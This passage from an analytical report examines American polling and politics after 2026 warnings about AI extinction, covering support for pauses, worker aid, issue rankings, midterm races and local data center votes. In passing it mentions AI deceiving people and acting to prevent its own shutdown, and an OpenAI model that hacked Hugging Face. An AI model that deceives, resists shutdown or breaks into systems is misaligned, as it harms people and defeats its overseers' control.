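|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven | None, because people rated each approach separately | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | Pause in development | Continuing to build powerful AI | 48% |
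| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down and two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban as above | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The AI Policy Institute's two results are the most useful because the same people answered both questions, and both questions proposed the same ban. Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The institute concluded that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for a ban, and its results support that conclusion.

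Bryson Gillette's respondents could support several approaches at once. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. A campaigner could truthfully say that most respondents supported a pause, but many of them would apparently have accepted slow, heavily regulated development instead.

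A permanent ban on superintelligence is less popular than a conditional one. After Bryson Gillette described "Superhuman AI" and its supposed benefits and risks to respondents, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control. People who think such a demonstration is impossible and people who expect it next year could both agree with that statement.

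### Help for displaced workers

Americans support protecting workers about as strongly as they support keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that each should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll cited by Public Citizen, almost 75% wanted government action to prevent job losses from AI.

A pollster who asks about "protecting workers" learns little about which policy people want. Preventing layoffs might require limits on automation, while helping people after a layoff might require unemployment benefits, retraining or a guaranteed income. An employer might oppose the limits but welcome public money for retraining, while a taxpayer might support the limits and oppose the spending. The AI Policy Institute mentioned retraining only in a package of rules for data centers that also covered security, transparency and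 extreme risks, so its poll could not isolate support for retraining.

Worry about jobs may not turn into support for any of these policies, as the experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggested.

### Whether the September warnings raised support

Most of the support for AI policy in the autumn 2026 polls existed before Coxon's post. The table compares earlier results with the nearest equivalents from polls taken afterward.

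Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* provides the earlier figure on pace. The figure on safety and foreign competition comes from Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, whose respondents chose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

| Opinion | Before Coxon's post | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
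| Caution or safety matters more than a lead over other countries | About 80% (Balara, December 2025) | 73% (Reuters) |
| Development should be slower | 77% (Axios, May 2025) | 77%, including 30% for a stop (Quinnipiac University) |
| Development should pause | Just under two-thirds (Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025) | 48% (Politico, in Landymore) |
| Opposition to a local data center | 65% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 72% (Quinnipiac, in Claims Journal) |

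Differences in wording make most of these comparisons rough. For example, 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Excluding the unsure group, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, 11 points more than in AP-NORC's later poll. That share probably did not fall so far during a month of extinction warnings, so small changes between pollsters are weak evidence of a shift in opinion. An opt-in YouGov poll for *The Economist* had found 71% saying "too fast" in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

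Data centers are the exception, because Quinnipiac asked the same question about them in March and September. The 7-point rise in opposition was probably real, since it exceeds the margin of error for the change, about 4.8 points. But Annenberg had found an even larger rise by July, and people can oppose a data center because they worry about electricity bills, without having heard an extinction warning.

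Demand for regulation had also been high for some time. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026), 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% said it had gone too far. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, barely more than chance would explain. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reported that in May, 77% of voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

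In Annenberg's panel, the share saying the government had done too little may have risen slightly before the September episode, from 65% in the early 2026 survey to 68% in the summer one. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise. Among people who answered both times, the average increase was 3.4 points, which also narrowly missed statistical significance. If Annenberg asks the same people again, a further increase would be better evidence about September than any comparison in the table, although other events in those months could still have caused it.

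Earlier warnings may have raised support more. In August 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause and the lab leaders' statement on extinction, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI. There is no matching poll from 2022, so nobody can tell how much of that support the warnings had created. Experiments show that frightening articles can raise support for regulation, at least for a few minutes. By September 2026, fewer people were left to persuade, and the headline figures would not have shown existing supporters becoming more determined.

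### Whether the two fears lead to different policies

People can want AI regulation without fearing extinction, and many who fear it do not want a halt to development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. At least 43% were therefore concerned about survival but chose something less than a stop.

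At least 11% of adults in the same poll must have supported safety standards without being concerned about human survival, because 86% supported the standards and only 75% either were concerned (73%) or gave no answer on survival (2%). They may have been thinking of fraud, privacy, jobs or people misusing AI. Misuse worried more of Quinnipiac's respondents than autonomous AI did.

The evidence on general pessimism about AI is better. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The survey doesn't show whether the pessimism or the view on regulation came first, since seeing an unregulated industry may make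 people pessimistic.

In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61% of respondents considered mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 66% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The similar figures suggest that both arguments can persuade people to oppose the technology. But other risks on the lists scored about as high, so respondents may have been expressing general unease rather than weighing each risk separately.

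The extinction argument appealed far more to people who scored well on Bryson Gillette's test of knowledge about AI. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The gap was smaller for unemployment as a reason not to build expert-level AI, at 67% and 53%. But the test gave points for saying that AI could already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the scores partly measured the same belief in AI's danger that they were meant to help explain.

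Age is another clue to how worry relates to policy support, but the polls conflict on whether younger people worry less. Voters under 35 were the least worried in the AI Policy Institute's survey, and only 50% of them preferred required review to voluntary review. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of development than people aged 60 or older, the Associated Press reported. AP-NORC used a probability panel of all adults, so its result is more reliable for the country as a whole.

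The same person can also have both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the highway around the clock, and then brought up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films.

No American pollster appears to have published how support for a pause, safety testing and help for workers varies with both fear of extinction and fear of job loss. A researcher with the individual answers could use a regression to estimate how much fear of extinction predicts support for a pause among people of the same party, age and education who are equally worried about jobs. If the two fears lead people to support different policies, fear of extinction should predict support for a pause or a ban, and fear of job loss should predict support for retraining and income support. If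 both fears predict support for all of these policies, the public may simply want someone to take charge.

### What politicians did with the warnings

Politicians' behavior changed much more in September than voters' poll answers did. More than twenty governors and members of Congress responded to Coxon's post by calling for regulation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Since most voters already favored caution, the post may have given politicians an occasion to act on a view that was politically safe.

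Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced that month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use. In November, Casar named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The original bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban.

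Some parts of the bill are more popular than others. A majority wants slower development, but support for a pause depends on the alternative offered. Only 30% of Bryson Gillette's respondents wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI. Casar's narrower proposal also targets the process that Coxon and Hubinger warned about, although pollsters have rarely asked about that process by name.

Senator Ted Cruz's "scary as hell" remark about extinction was notable because the Texas Republican had championed a failed attempt in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. But a senator can share the public's alarm without supporting a pause, and the remark did not commit him to any policy.

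Trump dismissed the danger and continued to oppose a slowdown, but on September 29, after lunch with technology executives at the White House, he announced that the industry would regulate itself. Claims Journal reported that the executives agreed to outside safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Dario Amodei had proposed outside evaluation two weeks earlier but had also asked governments to require it. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a similar choice in June, they preferred required review to voluntary review by almost three to one. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC finished interviewing before the announcement, so their results don't measure the public's reaction to it.

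Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Annenberg had earlier asked whether Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas, and more people answered "about the same" for AI regulation (24%) than for any other area. Still, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have regulated AI better. That 65-point gap was the smallest Annenberg found, but it shows how easily AI could become an ordinary partisan dispute.

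On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

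While a politician might use the warnings to seek votes, the plaintiffs in the lawsuit can present them as evidence that the companies knew of a danger and kept building. The companies can reply that warning the public about a risk is responsible, and that a possible future disaster is not an unfair business practice today. If the suit succeeds, or even becomes expensive, executives will have a reason to say less in public about their fears.

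## How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

Few of the voters who fear AI treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reported that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

About 2% of voters both expected extinction and listed AI as a priority (27 − 25). Another 4% listed AI but did not think extinction likely, so most of the voters who listed AI had some other reason. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Both figures are approximate because of rounding, and such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

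If the two answers were unrelated, 94% of the 27% who expected extinction would have left AI off their lists. That is 25% of everyone polled, the same share as in the poll. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone apparently did almost nothing to make voters rank it higher. This doesn't show that they "don't care", as the poll's headline put it, because each voter could list only two issues. Someone worried about the rent and a parent's medical bills would have had no room left for AI.

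### Polls after September 2026

AI remained far from the top of these rankings after Jacob Coxon's post. A month later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%, followed by presidential leadership (14%) and the economy (12%). AI was not among the 17 named categories in the results, and only 2% of voters fell under "other", so very few can have named AI itself, though some of those who said "the economy" may have had AI and jobs in mind.

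In an NBC News poll that October, 3% of voters said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Jain's 6% in June came from a question that allowed two answers, and would correspond to about 3% on a question that allowed one if AI was equally likely to be a voter's first or second choice. The two polls therefore show no rise, though they differ too much to rule out a small one. No pollster appears to have asked the same ranking question just before and just after the September episode.

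Voters also ranked familiar issues highest in other surveys before the midterms. The economy, health care and the war with Iran were the top issues in Gallup's poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), and the economy was the top issue in Pew's (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* described a poll, taken before September, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more over the past year than any other. It had already passed guns, climate change and abortion in importance. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff that spring, 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

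### Why the exit polls gave higher figures

On election day, far more voters said AI had mattered to them. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 people in all 50 states, about one in four called AI data centers crucial (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

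NBC's poll let voters call any number of issues important, so someone could call AI a major factor and still rank it below the other issues. Government corruption was important to 90% of voters, the cost of living to 89%, the war in Iran to 74%, immigration enforcement to 73%, and AI and data centers to 56%. These figures add up to 382%, which means the average voter gave high importance to nearly four of the five issues.

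Lundry describes an experiment by the pollster TrueDot that shows how much the wording of a question matters. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the original question only to people who said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33% reported an influence. The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points.

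OpenAI paid for the survey and had a reason to prefer a low number. But because respondents were split at random, the difference came from something about the questions rather than from who was asked. The first version may lead people to say data centers influenced them when they did not, while the second gives people in a hurry an easy answer.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Measure of importance | Share |
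|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | October 10–12 | Most important problem, in voters' own words | No AI category |
| NBC News, in Reason | October | AI data centers are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, in Lundry | October 29 | Data centers are the most important issue in one's vote | 3% |
| Jain, for The Argument | May 29–June 3 | AI is among one's top two issues | 6% |
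| AP Voter Poll, in Lundry | November | AI data centers are "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, in Lundry | October 29 | Data centers influenced one's vote, with a yes-or-no question first | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll, in Lundry | November 3 | AI and data centers are a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, in Lundry | October 29 | Data centers influenced one's vote, asked directly | 57% |

Almost all of these questions were about data centers, so they are little help in measuring concern about extinction. Voters could have called AI data centers crucial because they feared superintelligence or because they feared a higher power bill. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI.

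### The midterm campaigns

Several candidates who ran against data centers won. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown unseated Senator Jon Husted by about five points after his advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Voters there who opposed having a data center in their community backed Brown, according to CBS News (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott.

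Many of those people would have voted for Brown anyway. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, compared with 62% of Republicans, so opponents already leaned Democratic. Most Republicans who opposed one still voted for Republican candidates. Democrats also won by wide margins across the country, at a time when President Trump was unpopular on many issues.

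Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributed this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been the most willing to try a new issue. An exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), but that advantage does not necessarily mean the issue won them votes.

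### Why worried voters put other issues first

Pressure on household budgets is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In the poll that Gizmodo described, nearly two-thirds of respondents said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. Drew Altman, writing for the health policy organization KFF, argued in *Are Health Care Costs THE Top Issue for Voters?* (2026) that medical bills, food, gas, housing and utilities form a "stew of affordability worries" with no clear top issue. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38% picked the economy, 27% grocery costs and 10% data centers.

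Financial worries can't fully explain AI's ranking, because some of the problems voters ranked above it don't directly cost them money. In the October Economist/YouGov poll, 9% named political polarization as the country's most important problem and 6% named democracy and the rule of law.

Another possible explanation is that the parties do not differ clearly on AI. Worries about AI cross party lines, as Bull reported, and in the same October poll the parties were almost tied on who would handle AI better. A voter who fears AI has little reason to choose a candidate over it if both candidates promise the same thing. This helps explain why AI decided few votes, but not why so few people call it the country's biggest problem, since people complain about polarization without expecting either party to end it.

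Some voters may also believe only weakly that AI will cause human extinction. This fits the numbers in The Argument's poll, since people who firmly expect AI to kill everyone should be at least somewhat more likely to list AI as a priority. TrueDot's experiment supports the broader point that some people will agree with a suggestion in a survey question but stop agreeing when the question changes. But TrueDot did not ask about extinction, and some people who firmly believe AI will cause it may think the danger is decades away.

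The evidence that people feel powerless is weaker. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers. But those people were still voting, so their frustration had not made them give up. Focus groups offer some support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that workers cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A pollster could test the idea by asking people who expect extinction whether the government could do anything to prevent it. If feeling powerless keeps people from making AI a priority, those who answer no should be less likely to make it one.

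### The case for talking about concrete harms

The remaining explanation is that extinction is too remote and abstract to move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* made this argument in November 2025. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation wrote the paper with three colleagues from Seismic and two other organizations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want stronger regulation, but they argue that campaigners will not build a public movement by talking about extinction.

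Their first evidence is worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" had also jumped after two earlier deaths, in 2023 and 2024.

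The comparison suggests that the best-known warnings led few people to search for regulation, but it is weak evidence about what people wanted. Google Trends figures are relative, so a modest number of searches can appear close to zero when compared with a very popular term. People who support regulation have little need to search for it, and American polls in 2023 already found large majorities in favor of slowing AI. The data also cover the whole world and end a year before Coxon resigned. Trippenbach and his colleagues call the data "illustrative but limited".

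Trippenbach and his colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the lack of interest. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they engage less with information unconnected to their own lives. A possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that the paper credits with affecting opinion and policy. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, while nobody has a comparable memory of AI. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

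Their second source of evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

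Messages about jobs scored best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between messages. But each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score, and better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk. The test also measured what people thought would make them act, not whether they acted, and the focus groups suggest that worry about jobs often leads to no political action.

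Trippenbach and his colleagues propose that campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also help against a catastrophe. A law passed after a teenager's death could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They also warn that politicians might stop at narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

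### What the focus groups added

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, reached a partly different conclusion in July and August 2026. It held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they heard a script. In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

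Engagious then replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Like *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Engagious recommends opening with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. But the firm found that people would then take catastrophic risks seriously if the script included a real event.

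The result suggests that a warning from an insider may persuade some audiences less than an incident does, but this is far from certain. Focus groups are small, Engagious published no participant numbers, and its purpose was to find a persuasive case for safety rules. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. For instance, the second version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a complaint that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

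Participants in the first round also supported six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

### Data centers and organized opposition

Voters mostly backed restrictions on data centers, where the downsides of AI were local and visible. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them with 73% of about 260,000 votes, by Lundry's count. Ballotpedia, which used a narrower list, counted 40 wins in 41 measures.

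The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings and overturned each with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed that summer. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, overturned their council's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant. Voters in Alhambra, California, locked in a ban, and seven measures in Maine proposed moratoriums or pauses. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, noted that Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years.

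The places that held votes were not typical, since many had a proposed project or an organized campaign, but national surveys also show broad and often intense opposition. In the spring, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). University of Massachusetts researchers found 65% opposed in August, including 52% of Republicans. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 28% of respondents gave environmental reasons in their own words and 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise.

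Opposition to data centers was stronger closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers across the country, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Ballot results followed a similar pattern. The restrictive side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project and 51% on five procedural rules that never mentioned data centers. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where roughly three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required a public hearing and an outside review for large industrial projects. Different towns voted on different measures, so the Stockton poll is the better comparison.

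This supports the idea that people respond more to a nearby and specific threat. But residents could also oppose data centers by attending a council meeting, collecting signatures and voting no, while voters have had no local ballot measure on superintelligence. Lundry argues that data centers became an outlet for anger about prices because people cannot vote against the cost of groceries. The chance to vote on data centers may therefore have mattered as much as their visibility, and the November results cannot separate the two effects.

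The votes are also an early test of the hope that concrete grievances will lead to broader AI rules. So far they have mainly produced limits on land use. A town that bans a large data center does not change how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models, and the developer can look for another site. The Massachusetts researchers think the election gave Democrats a reason to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda, but a law that covers only data centers' use of electricity and water could resolve many local complaints without addressing the risk of extinction.
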